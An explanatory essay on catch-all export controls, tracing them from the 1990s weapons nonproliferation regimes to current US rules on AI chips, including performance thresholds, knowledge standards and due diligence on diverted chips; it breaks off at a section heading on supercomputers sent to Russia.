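# Catch-all end-use and end-user export controls, from weapons nonproliferation to AI chips

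## What a catch-all control is and where AI chips fit

An export control is a law that requires a seller to get an export license from the government before sending certain goods, software or technical know-how abroad. Most export controls apply to items on a control list, a published list that defines items by their technical specifications. A catch-all control instead requires a license because of what an item will be used for or who will use it, whether or not the item is on any list. Governments adopted catch-all controls to keep ordinary industrial equipment out of nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programs. The United States now applies them, and some loosely related controls, to the chips that train and run AI models and to the data centers that house those chips.

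Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, traces the problem of deciding which goods to control back to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who sorted goods into those useful only in war, those useless in war, and those useful in both war and peace. Weapons clearly belong on a control list and toys clearly don't, but it is harder to decide about the third group, which officials now call dual-use goods. These include pumps, machine tools and AI chips.

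### How an export license works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Three kinds of transaction can require a license. An export sends an item out of the United States, and a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines the third kind, an in-country transfer, as a change in end use or end user, so the item need not move.

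If a company in California ships a rack of AI servers to a data center in Malaysia, that is an export. If the data center then sells half the servers to a firm in Thailand, that is a reexport. If it sells the rest to a company down the road, or keeps them but uses them for something else, that is an in-country transfer. The Malaysian company may need a US license for each of these later steps, even if no American takes part, because the servers remain under US jurisdiction after they leave the country.

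Most trade needs no license. Sellers must work out for themselves whether a particular sale needs one, by classifying the item, looking up the country and asking about the customer, so BIS mostly sees the transactions they bring to it.

When a license is needed, the party that wants to ship applies through BIS's online filing system. For AI chips, BIS also requires a purchase order and the total computing power of the shipment, and it generally limits the license to the quantity on the order. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, then approves or denies the application, starting from a published licensing policy. "Case-by-case review" means officials weigh the application on its merits, and "presumption of denial" means the applicant should expect a refusal.

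A license requirement and a licensing policy can change independently. In January 2026 BIS (2026) moved some AI chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but the chips still needed a license. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the new policy covers only exports from the United States, while reexports and in-country transfers still face a presumption of denial. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States before it can be exported to China under case-by-case review.

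### How a buyer gets around a list

Fertilizer and drug factories use pumps whose internal surfaces are made of a nickel alloy that resists strong acids, and a nerve agent plant needs them too. No government wants to license every pump, so the control list covers corrosion-resistant pumps above some flow rate. If the threshold were 600 liters an hour, a weapons program that needs 1,000 could order two pumps rated at 550 and run them side by side. A seller with only the list to go by would find that the pumps are not on it and ship them, without anyone having to lie.

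Officials could lower the threshold, but they would have to license many innocent sales, and the buyer could still order three smaller pumps. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls* describes this trade-off. Governments set technical parameters narrowly so that only the most relevant items need a license, and use a catch-all to cover items just under the threshold or not yet on the list.

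The catch-all does not change the 600-liter threshold. The smaller pump needs a license if the authorities tell the seller that it may be headed for a chemical weapons program. If the seller learns this independently, it must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a license. The seller can ship the same pump to a fertilizer factory without a license.

Evans describes export control systems as resting on three assumptions: that governments can define the items to control, know whom to keep them from, and can actually control them. A catch-all largely does without the definition, so it depends much more on knowing the customer. A customs officer can check a pump's flow rate against a data sheet but can't tell from the pump what its buyer intends. The Consortium describes catch-alls as particularly reliant on intelligence and on exporters' diligence.

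### The regimes, the EAR and part 744

Much of the content of national control lists comes from four export control regimes, informal groups of supplier states that agree on lists and guidelines:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which seven supplier countries formed in 1974 after India's first nuclear test, covers nuclear items and related dual-use equipment.
- The Australia Group, founded in 1985 after UN investigators looked into chemical weapons use in the Iran–Iraq War, covers chemical and biological weapons and the equipment for making them.
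- The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the Group of Seven created in 1987, covers missiles and drones able to deliver such weapons.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement, in operation since 1996, covers conventional arms and the dual-use goods that go with them.

The regimes decide by consensus, and their decisions are not legally binding. Each member state writes the lists into its own legislation and grants or refuses its own licenses. All four regimes have adopted some form of catch-all clause. The next section describes how they did so.

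In the United States those commitments end up in the EAR, along with many controls that Washington has added alone. The regulations have a part for each job, as the table of contents of BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) lays out. Part 734 defines terms such as in-country transfer, part 736 contains the general prohibitions, and part 738 explains the control list and the Country Chart, a grid that matches reasons for control to destinations. The control list itself is in part 774. The end-use and end-user controls, including the catch-alls, are in part 744. (The two numbers are easy to mix up.)

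An end-use control depends on what the item is for. In October 2022, for example, BIS began to require a license for certain items intended for a "supercomputer" in China, whoever owned the machine. An end-user control depends on who receives the item, whatever that party plans to do with it. A seller can check a name or an address fairly easily, but a buyer can set up a new company with a new name. An end-use control still applies if the buyer changes its name, but to detect a forbidden use, the seller has to find out what happens inside a building it may never visit.

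### How the control list describes an AI chip

BIS first put advanced AI chips on the control list in the same October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A year later, it rewrote the entry in a 2023 rule also titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, and added ".z" paragraphs elsewhere on the list for products that contain the chips, so that a buyer cannot avoid the chip entry by ordering a whole server. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) uses "advanced computing items" for both the chips and the machines. The newest rules use "super intelligence" or "SI" items for the same goods, because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

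The chip entry has the classification number 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods, as opposed to software or technology. The version in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shows how a list entry is organized. It starts with the reasons for control, here regional stability and anti-terrorism, and the destinations each reason covers. It then lists license exceptions, followed by the technical description that determines whether the entry covers a given chip.

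For the top tier, 3A090.a, the description rests on total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third) the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The industry counts each of these as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. In practice, TPP is the chip's data-sheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

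Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, shows how TPP is calculated. Nvidia lists the main version at 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but this assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. The TPP definition allows only the figure without sparsity, which is half as large, at 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by 8, the number of bits, gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit figure, also halved and then multiplied by 16, gives the same TPP. Using the listed 8-bit figure without halving it would give about 31,700.

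A data center chip falls under 3A090.a at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. When BIS revised its supercomputer controls in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), it measured the machines by their speed on 64-bit numbers, which physics simulations need. The H100's best 64-bit speed is 67 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that by 64 gives 4,288, so the chip would fall below the threshold if judged on 64-bit arithmetic alone. TPP also counts speed on the shorter numbers that most AI work uses.

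A lower TPP threshold of 1,600 applies to chips with a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimeters. A data center chip with a TPP of 1,800 and 300 square millimeters of logic silicon has a density of 6.0, so 3A090.a covers it even though its TPP is far below 4,800. This makes it harder to avoid the control by selling several small chips in place of one big one. A second tier, 3A090.b, covers some weaker chips below these limits.

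The trick still works to some extent. A chip with a TPP of 2,390 and a density of 3.1 falls just outside both tiers. Nvidia built its H20 for this kind of gap. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) calls it a downgraded chip "designed specifically to comply" with the thresholds. The think tank points out that per-chip performance has limited strategic relevance where buyers can network chips into clusters, much as the weapons buyer ran the pumps side by side. The US later required a license to export the H20 to China anyway.

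### Item, destination, use and user

A license rule can depend on the item, the destination, or the use and user. Most rules combine these tests, and much of the confusion about chip controls comes from people losing track of which tests a rule applies.

The destination test uses Country Groups, lists of countries that BIS treats alike. The important one here is D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Hong Kong counts as part of China, but BIS's *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule* (2023) treats Macau as a separate destination, so the chip rules usually read "D:5 or Macau". BIS can change the rules for a country by moving it to another group. In July 2026, BIS (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from two of the restricted D groups to the favored group A:5, which gave its government and approved companies license-free access to advanced chips.

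The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the destination test for the top tier, 3A090.a chips, to the whole world. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but formally rescinded it only in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the license requirement went back to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand added because of the risk of diversion.

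The rules that matter most for the rest of the story compare as follows.

| Rule | Item | Destination | Use or user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic weapons catch-all | Any, listed or not | Varies | Nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programs |
| Ordinary chip licensing | Listed chips and products containing them | D:1, D:4, D:5 and five added countries | Generally any |
| Headquarters rule (2023) | Top-tier chips and products containing them | Anywhere outside the US | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau |
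| Data center rule (2026) | Listed chips and products containing them | Anywhere | Data centers supplying significant computing power to those companies |

A classic catch-all control can apply to any item, including AI chips, but only when the item is for a narrowly defined forbidden purpose. In its May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned that the "catch-all controls" of part 744 may require a license for AI chips when the seller has "knowledge" that the resulting AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of such use.

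Most rules written specially for AI chips instead keep a short list of items and drop the destination test, widen the purpose, or both. BIS introduced the headquarters rule in November 2023 as an end-user control in part 744, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The rule is now in section 742.6, among the list-based controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. Its location in the regulations is a poor guide to how it works. It has no forbidden purpose, so the German office of a Chinese furniture retailer needs a license for an H100 just as a Chinese missile laboratory does.

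The data center rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), goes further because it applies even if the Chinese company never possesses a chip. Again, the seller need not know of any weapons project. BIS justifies the rule by the danger that such computing power could train models useful for weapons, espionage or cyberattacks. In a classic catch-all, a danger of that kind would itself trigger the license requirement, but under this rule the trigger is supplying a large amount of computing power to a company from a restricted country.

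"Catch-all" therefore has a looser sense when people apply it to chip controls. Strictly, it means a rule that can cover any item, and neither the headquarters rule nor the data center rule does that. They resemble a catch-all because they depend on the user or the use, not just the shipping address. They also place a different burden on the seller. A pump maker has to worry about a customer's secret intentions, which are rarely a problem but hard to discover. A chip seller knows from the data sheet that the product is listed, and on every sale has to establish who ultimately owns the customer and, since November 2026, whose work the chips will do.

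## How the weapons regimes adopted the clause

In the late 1980s, a network of Western suppliers helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, southwest of Tripoli. The main contractor was Imhausen-Chemie, a West German company. Libya insisted that the plant made medicines, and an official could hardly disprove that from a shipping invoice, since the two kinds of plant need much the same equipment. At a 1990 conference, the researcher Jean Pascal Zanders traced an indirect supply route from Imhausen through the Belgian port of Antwerp (The Trench, 2018). Brockmann (2025) writes in *The Australia Group at 40* that the exposure of the affair led to significantly stronger export controls on chemical weapons and the chemicals used to make them.

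In 1991 the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group affiliated with the University of Wisconsin's law school, counted 771 export licenses that the Commerce Department had approved for Iraq from 1985 through 1990. The licenses were all for dual-use goods and were worth $1.5 billion. Only about $500 million worth of the goods reached Iraq, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Study: Commerce Dept. aided Iraqi arms buildup* (1991), because some contracts fell through and sanctions followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990.

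Some of the applications made the military purpose plain. In early 1988 Commerce let a German company ship $1.4 million of American machine tools and lasers to Iraq for "general military repair applications such as jet engines, rocket cases, etc." The buyer was a procurement agent for Iraq's Scud missile program. The Wisconsin group also found that the Pentagon had warned Commerce in late 1986 about Sa'ad 16, a site where Iraq was working on missiles and unconventional arms. Commerce still licensed more than $1.6 million of computers, electronics and test equipment after that for organizations tied to the research there. Commerce replied that it had decided every license under the policies then in effect. Some of its officials said they had no authority to block most of the sales after the State Department took Iraq off its terrorism list in 1982.

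The 771 licenses are weak evidence for a catch-all control. A catch-all makes an exporter apply for a license, and these exporters had already done so. The government granted the licenses even though it had the name of the buyer and, in the rocket case, the intended use in writing.

The better argument for a catch-all is that weapons programs can use goods that need no license. Nilsson (2000) gave the Commerce Department's account in *"Catch All" Controls*. He said the United States discovered before and during the Gulf War that Iraq had used low-level dual-use items to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. No control list was likely to cover all such items.

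### The Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative

The United States already had a nuclear catch-all. Nilsson dates it to the early 1980s, when the government began to control otherwise unrestricted goods headed for work on nuclear weapons, reactors and fuel.

Officials did not always apply the catch-all rule. In 1989, according to press reports collected by the Wisconsin group, the Commerce Department told a New Jersey company that it could sell Iraq a sophisticated furnace without a license, even though company officials worried that the furnace might help a nuclear weapons program. The White House stopped the shipment in June 1990, after people at the Pentagon heard about it and intervened.

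President George H. W. Bush extended the nuclear rule to other weapons through the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative (EPCI), which the White House (1990) announced on December 13, 1990. Under its catch-all rule, exporters would need a license for any export that might be related to the development of missiles or of chemical or biological weapons, as they already did for nuclear weapons. The initiative also included an ordinary list control, which would require a license to ship any of 50 chemicals useful for making chemical weapons, wherever the buyer was. US citizens who knowingly took part in spreading missile technology or chemical weapons would face civil and criminal penalties.

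On the same day, Bush approved several long-delayed exports of high-performance computers to Brazil, India and China, with safeguards meant to keep them in civilian use. Gary Milhollin, the director of the Wisconsin Project, told Congress the following April that the Brazilian machine was going to an aircraft company with a history of helping Iraq develop long-range missiles.

The regulations came out on March 7, 1991, a week after the fighting in the Gulf ended. According to the White House (1991), they covered equipment, chemicals and whole plants for making chemical or biological weapons. They also covered the activities of exporters and citizens who "know or are informed" that their efforts will assist a foreign missile, chemical or biological weapons program. An exporter may know about a forbidden use from its own dealings with the customer, or the government may inform it of one.

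Milhollin (1991), in *Sensitive U.S. Exports to WMD Procurement Agents in Iraq*, called the administration's measures "a few band-aids where a tourniquet is needed". He complained that EPCI did nothing about dual-use nuclear goods and made no real change in how the government handled license applications. The first complaint was a little unfair, because the nuclear catch-all was already in force. The second was harder to answer, since by his account the Pentagon saw only roughly 100 of the many thousands of cases Commerce processed each year. If licensing officers had approved an application that mentioned rocket cases, sending them more applications would not help much. Milhollin wanted Congress to give licensing decisions to the Defense Department, arguing that Commerce could not both promote trade and police it.

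### From Washington to the other suppliers

If only American companies had to refuse a sale, the buyer could go to a German or Japanese company instead. US exporters made this point repeatedly, and the administration largely agreed. In its March 1991 statement, it conceded that the United States could not succeed alone and promised to seek allied support through the regimes.

The Australia Group agreed on the list of chemicals much faster than on a catch-all. Congress's audit office, GAO (1991), reported that in May 1991, two months after the American rule, every member agreed to control all 50 precursors worldwide by the end of the year. The group took another eleven years to add a catch-all to its guidelines. Governments can compare lists of chemicals line by line, but a catch-all commits them to act on suspicions they may not share.

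Europe moved first. According to *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study by Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, only Germany and Japan then had a knowledge rule like the American one that covered any kind of commodity. The German rule also covered goods for conventional arms, which the American one did not. In talks on a common European law, however, Germany had apparently signaled that it would accept a narrower rule, under which exporters would have to seek a license only if the government had warned them, and only for goods for weapons of mass destruction and missiles.

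The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 3381/94* (1994) applied from July 1995. Article 4 required exporters to get an authorization for unlisted goods if their authorities had informed them that the goods "are or may be intended" for weapons of mass destruction. *Council Regulation (EC) No 1334/2000* (2000) replaced it and extended the catch-all to some unlisted goods for conventional arms, such as parts for military equipment that had earlier been exported illegally from the same member state.

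The Australia Group followed in June 2002, adding a catch-all to its guidelines at a meeting in Paris. According to its press release, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Australia Group Agrees New CBW Export Control Measures, June 6* (2002), this was the first time any regime had put a catch-all in its public guidelines. The members met nine months after the September 11 attacks and were concerned about terrorism. They also lowered the licensing threshold for fermenters, which are tanks for growing microbes, from 100 liters to 20. A terrorist group might need only a small fermenter, and the catch-all could still cover those below the new threshold.

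Fifteen of the Australia Group's 33 member countries belonged to the EU and so already had a catch-all in their law, which probably helps explain why the group's clause reads so much like the European one. At first the clause was in a separate set of provisions for members only. The group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) include it as guideline 7, in the main text that the group encourages all countries to adopt. A non-member that adheres to the guidelines therefore takes on the catch-all too.

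The other regimes followed within two years. The Missile Technology Control Regime adopted a similar clause in 2003 for unlisted items that may be intended for delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. In December of that year, the Wassenaar Arrangement's members agreed on a statement about unlisted dual-use items for military use. The statement applies only to destinations under a UN arms embargo or a regional embargo that the exporting state observes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a clause in 2004, at its plenary meeting in Göteborg, Sweden.

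Shortly before that meeting, on April 28, 2004, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540. Unlike the regimes' guidelines, the resolution obliges every UN member to control exports of items related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, and to establish end-user controls. But it does not mention a catch-all clause, and it largely leaves each government to decide which controls are "appropriate". A country that adopted a control list and a system for checking customers could reasonably claim to comply without requiring licenses for unlisted items.

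### What an exporter has to do under each text

The table sets out the main differences.

| Text | Forbidden use | When the government warns the exporter | When the exporter finds out for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules (nuclear early 1980s, others 1991) | Nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programs | License needed | License needed |
| EU regulations (1994, 2000) | Nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and missiles for them; from 2000 some military uses | License needed | Must notify the authorities, who decide |
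| Australia Group (2002) | Chemical or biological weapons | License needed | Must notify the authorities, who decide |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (2003) | Delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction | License needed | Must notify the authorities, so far as national law allows |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (2003) | Military use in embargoed destinations | License needed | Must notify the authorities, who decide |
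| Nuclear Suppliers Group (2004) | "Nuclear explosive activity" | Left to national practice | Left to national practice |

Under guideline 7 of the Australia Group, a company that sells pumps just under the control list's threshold must notify its government if it learns that a customer wants them for a nerve agent plant. It can ship the pumps if officials decide that requiring a license is not "expedient". The guideline sets no deadline for that decision and leaves it to each country's law whether the company must hold the pumps in the meantime.

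An American company in the same position needs a license as soon as it knows. Telling the government is not enough, and shipping without a license breaks the law even if no official knows of the customer. BIS may still grant the license, so the pumps could reach the same customer under either system. But if officials do nothing, the American company can't ship, whereas the Australia Group's text requires no license until officials act.

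The wording also requires different levels of certainty from governments and exporters. A government can trigger guideline 7 by informing the exporter that the goods "may be intended" for weapons, but the exporter has a duty of its own only if it is aware that they "are intended" for weapons. A salesman who is only uneasy about a customer therefore has no clear duty to report it. The American standard is stricter. Nilsson told exporters that a company must apply for a license if it knows, or has reason to believe, that an export will end up in a weapons program.

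The Nuclear Suppliers Group's clause is short and looser about procedure. Members should require a license, under their own licensing practices, for unlisted items that "are or may be intended" for nuclear explosive activity. The clause doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. A member could rely entirely on warnings from its government or make every exporter responsible for what it knows, and either would seem to meet the commitment. Because the clause is limited to nuclear explosive activity, it is also narrower than the American nuclear catch-all, which covered work on reactors and fuel as well as weapons.

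### Why one refusal does not bind the others

For listed goods, the Australia Group has a rule against undercutting. If one member has refused a license, another may approve an "essentially identical" export only after consulting the first. An export is essentially identical if it is the same chemical or biological agent, or if it is equipment with the same or similar specifications and performance, sold to the same consignee. The second member has to hear the first member's reasons but can still approve the sale.

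The guidelines state that the no-undercut policy does not apply to "denials of items under national catch-all provisions". Suppose Germany stops a shipment of unlisted pumps because its intelligence service suspects the buyer, who then places the same order with a company in another member state. If the pumps were listed, that country's officials would have to consult Germany before approving the sale. Because the pumps are unlisted, the second company may not need a license. Its government can stop the sale under its own catch-all, but only if it learns of the danger.

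The Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group both encourage their members to exchange information on relevant catch-all denials, which is a good deal weaker than requiring them to consult one another. The Office of Technology Assessment had earlier explained that notice of denials in the nuclear group keeps a buyer turned down in one country from simply finding a supplier in another that has no suspicions of its own. It thought the information would be especially useful to governments without large intelligence services, which are also the least likely to detect a suspicious buyer of unlisted goods by themselves.

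Governments have some reason to hesitate before consulting on every catch-all denial. These denials often rest on intelligence, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that identifying suspect buyers can alert them, expose the source of the information, or lead a front company to close and reopen under another name. Members' catch-alls also differ in breadth, so a strict no-undercut rule could make one country's exporters wait for consultations over ordinary pumps because another country had a broader law or a more cautious licensing office. But the exemption still leaves a gap, because a buyer refused in one member country can look for a supplier in another.

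### Why states accepted it, and who objected

Governments had options besides catch-all clauses. A British Foreign Office paper from the early 1990s, summarized in Nonproarchive's *Pages 3-7 from FCO 177-1346* (2023), discussed harmonizing control lists and keeping lists of high-risk countries alongside catch-all clauses for unlisted goods. It also raised concerns about balancing desirable controls with practical ones. A longer control list would have burdened every sale of the items on it. A country list would have offended the countries named, and a weapons program could have evaded it by buying through a neighboring country.

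The timing also favored a catch-all, because Western governments were dismantling the Cold War export controls they had coordinated through a committee known as COCOM. According to Nilsson, the United States processed 175,000 individual licenses in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. He describes EPCI as the tool for balancing this freer trade against the danger of weapons proliferation. Milhollin saw that danger in the filament winders and high-speed cameras that he expected COCOM to release. The winders can make parts for uranium centrifuges, and the cameras can record the shock waves used to detonate a fission bomb. A catch-all let a government drop such items from a list while keeping some power to stop a particular sale.

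The clause could also bring in information. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the example of calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. Iraq had built them for its nuclear weapons program. If another country's military research center ordered suitable parts, the supplier might realize what they were for but feel no obligation to tell anyone if the parts were on no list. A rule based on the supplier's knowledge would oblige it to come forward, and the government might learn of a weapons program it had missed.

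The vagueness made agreement easier. The regimes work by consensus, and a clause that lets each government decide when a license is "expedient", or follow its own licensing practices, commits a reluctant member to very little. Two countries can also both have a catch-all on paper while one uses it every month and the other almost never.

American exporters objected that the knowledge test made them do intelligence work for the government, and that refusing a sale achieved nothing if a foreign competitor would make it. Supporters of the controls answered that this was like selling a gun to a criminal because another shop would. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that most exporters had no wish to sell to weapons programs but feared losing legitimate customers to licensing delays. It also thought that partial controls could still slow a program down, depending on the buyer's money and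 skill and on how far the work had progressed.

Developing countries complained more broadly that the regimes were clubs of rich states that held back their industries. India's space program shows why the two sides argued about different things. The rocket that India launched in September 1993 was meant to put an Earth-observation satellite into orbit, but the Office of Technology Assessment noted that it could also serve as an intercontinental missile. Faced with controls on missile technology, India had developed its own high-strength steel and solid propellant for the first stage. A catch-all extends this kind of dispute to unlisted parts, because officials in a supplier country may have to decide whether such a part is for a space launcher or a missile, and the buyer cannot look up the answer in a published list.

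The complaint against the Australia Group was sharpest over the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. *The Future of the Australia Group*, a 1993 options paper from the Federation of American Scientists, called the group an informal cartel of suppliers. One option it considered was to dissolve the group once the treaty took effect. Another was to keep the controls for a time and assure developing countries that the controls would end for states in full compliance. The treaty took effect in 1997, and the group added the catch-all in 2002.

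The group's one reassurance is that its guidelines are not intended to impede trade that "could not contribute" to chemical or biological weapons. This reassurance is limited, since nearly any chemical equipment could contribute to a weapon. The argument has since moved to the UN General Assembly, where, Brockmann writes, China has put forward three resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology that criticize the regimes. China is itself a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which it joined in 2004, the year the group adopted its catch-all.

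## What the exporter must know and ask

The American weapons catch-all requires a license to export an unlisted item, such as a pump, once the exporter "knows" that the customer wants it for a forbidden weapons program. Few customers disclose such plans, and a seller who wants the business has some reason not to find out. The EAR therefore define knowledge broadly, and BIS tells exporters when they have to ask questions.

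### What counts as knowledge

The definition dates from 1996, and its wording outlived a proposal by BIS, in the Federal Register (2004), to amend it. An exporter can have knowledge of a circumstance in two ways, and the definition adds a rule about proof:

- The exporter has positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is "substantially certain to occur". An order that mentions rocket cases would do.
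- The exporter is unsure but has "an awareness of a high probability" that the circumstance exists or will occur. The regulation puts no number on "high".
- Officials can infer this awareness from evidence that the exporter consciously disregarded facts it had, or willfully avoided learning them.

A seller who didn't ask because he had guessed the answer therefore has a poor defense. Compliance & Enforcement, a blog at New York University, explains that the high-probability standard targets willful blindness, and sums it up as the question "What did you really think was happening?" American anti-bribery law has used the same standard since 1988 against companies that pay bribes through agents.

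The definition of knowledge doesn't clearly separate knowledge from carelessness. It seems to exclude a seller who was merely careless and never thought of the possibility. But it also includes "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of knowledge, and in ordinary English a person can have reason to know something he never thought of.

Knowledge also matters outside the catch-all. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to sell, finance, store or service an item if they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export rules in connection with it. A criminal conviction requires willfulness as well as knowledge. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) with Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip design tools, lists among the elements of the crime that the defendant acted "knowingly and willfully".

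When a cloud company buys AI chips, BIS's May 2025 policy statement makes the weapons catch-all depend on the seller knowing both that the company will train a model for a party headquartered in China and that the model has one of the forbidden uses. The seller might well learn the first fact from the cloud company's website, but even most of the company's staff might not know the second.

The government can also supply the knowledge, for example by sending a letter to one company or publishing what it believes for a whole industry. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) describes a BIS warning that advanced chips designed by Chinese companies, including three of Huawei's Ascend models, were probably made in violation of American rules. A company that used one would risk breaching General Prohibition 10. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule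 Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the warning as conferring BIS's own knowledge on industry.

European law lets each member state add a third trigger to the government's warning and the exporter's own awareness. Under the EU regulation of 2000 and its 2021 successor, a state may require an authorization when the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a forbidden use. The American test falls roughly between awareness and suspicion. An exporter who thinks there is one chance in four that his pumps are going to a weapons plant has grounds for suspecting it, but is hardly aware of a high probability of it. In Europe, his duty to seek an authorization would depend on which country he was exporting from.

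Export Law Blog pointed out that neither the EAR's definition of knowledge nor its section on violations settles whether every employee's knowledge counts as the company's. The Commerce Department warned that it can in 1993 guidance, which the Office of Technology Assessment reprinted, and advised companies to make sure that what employees learn reaches senior people who can evaluate it.

### One order, step by step

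The same guidance explains what an exporter should do with a doubtful order, and BIS still refers exporters to its "Know Your Customer" guidance. Suppose a California company receives an order for 500 servers, each with eight H100 chips, from a new cloud company in Chile. The chips are on the control list, but Chile is not one of the destinations for which exporters need a license to ship them.

The seller first screens the names of the buyer, the shipper and the data center against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with other government blacklists, and finds no match. If nothing else looks odd, the seller has no duty under the 1993 guidance to "go behind" what the customer has told it.

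Then an engineer notices that the data center has a two-megawatt electricity supply. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 500 of them need about five megawatts, before any cooling. The customer may have a second building, or may have miscalculated, or most of the servers may be going somewhere else. This is a red flag. (Nilsson, the Commerce official, gave the simpler example of a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer.)

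The seller now has a duty to inquire. It asks for the electricity contract, the addresses where the servers will run and the names of the customer's owners. It must not "self-blind", which means cutting off information that would normally reach it, as a sales manager would by telling the customer to stop putting such details in emails.

The seller's next step depends on the answers. If the customer shows a contract for a second site, an engineer finds a suitable building there, and the ownership records show a Chilean family, the seller can keep the documents and ship. If the records show a parent company in Shenzhen, the headquarters rule requires a license, even if the explanation about electricity is good. If the customer sends a vague letter and asks the seller to hurry, the red flag remains. The seller can then refuse the order, or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a license application,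 and wait. If it ships anyway and the servers turn up in China, the missing three megawatts become evidence of what the seller knew.

The guidance does not specify how thoroughly the seller must check. It also does not stop the buyer from taking the right electricity contract to a second seller, who would see no red flag.

### The May 2025 guidance on diverted chips

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds 11 red flags to the standing list. Several concern the customer's identity. The buyer of a large quantity of chips may give only a home address, have almost no online presence, or share an address with a blacklisted company. Its website may look different in English and in another language. The party that takes delivery may be a mail center or some other business with no use for a large number of AI chips. The seller may be unable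 to find out where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, or where anyone will install the chips.

A data center raises a red flag if its operator cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling and floor space for the servers, as with the one in Chile. A cloud company also raises a red flag if it cannot affirm that none of its users is headquartered in China.

The first two items on BIS's list are much less useful. The first covers customers that received no advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, and the second covers customers that received some before then but have received significantly more since. After four years of AI investment, there can't be many customers that avoid both. Read literally, these two flags require sellers to inquire into nearly every sale. In practice, a seller has to treat them as minor and look harder when they appear alongside another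 warning sign, such as a missing address.

BIS also lists seven due diligence actions, mainly for new customers and cloud companies outside a group of favored countries. The seller should check when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its line of business fits the order. It should tell the customer that American rules apply to the chips and get a signed certificate naming the end user and end use. The data center should confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS calls it best practice for the supplier to visit or use an independent auditor.

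The last action is to find out whether the data center can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. BIS wants additional scrutiny at or above that size. At 10 kilowatts a server, 10 megawatts would run about 1,000 of the servers in the Chilean example, or 8,000 chips. BIS worries that a data center this large could rent out enough computing power to train AI models for Chinese companies, even if every chip stays where the seller delivered it. Too little power is also a concern, because it suggests that the chips will be moved.

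BIS presents much of its guidance as best practices and suggestions, and a seller does not break the law merely by skipping a site visit. The guidance matters legally because of how knowledge is defined. Once BIS has published a red flag, a seller that saw it and shipped anyway will find it harder to argue that it suspected nothing. Many of the recommended actions, however, produce a document signed by the customer, and a dishonest customer will sign it. BIS suggests checking the document for inconsistencies, such as a phone number from the wrong country, and treats a refusal to sign as a possible red flag.

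### The supercomputers that went to Russia

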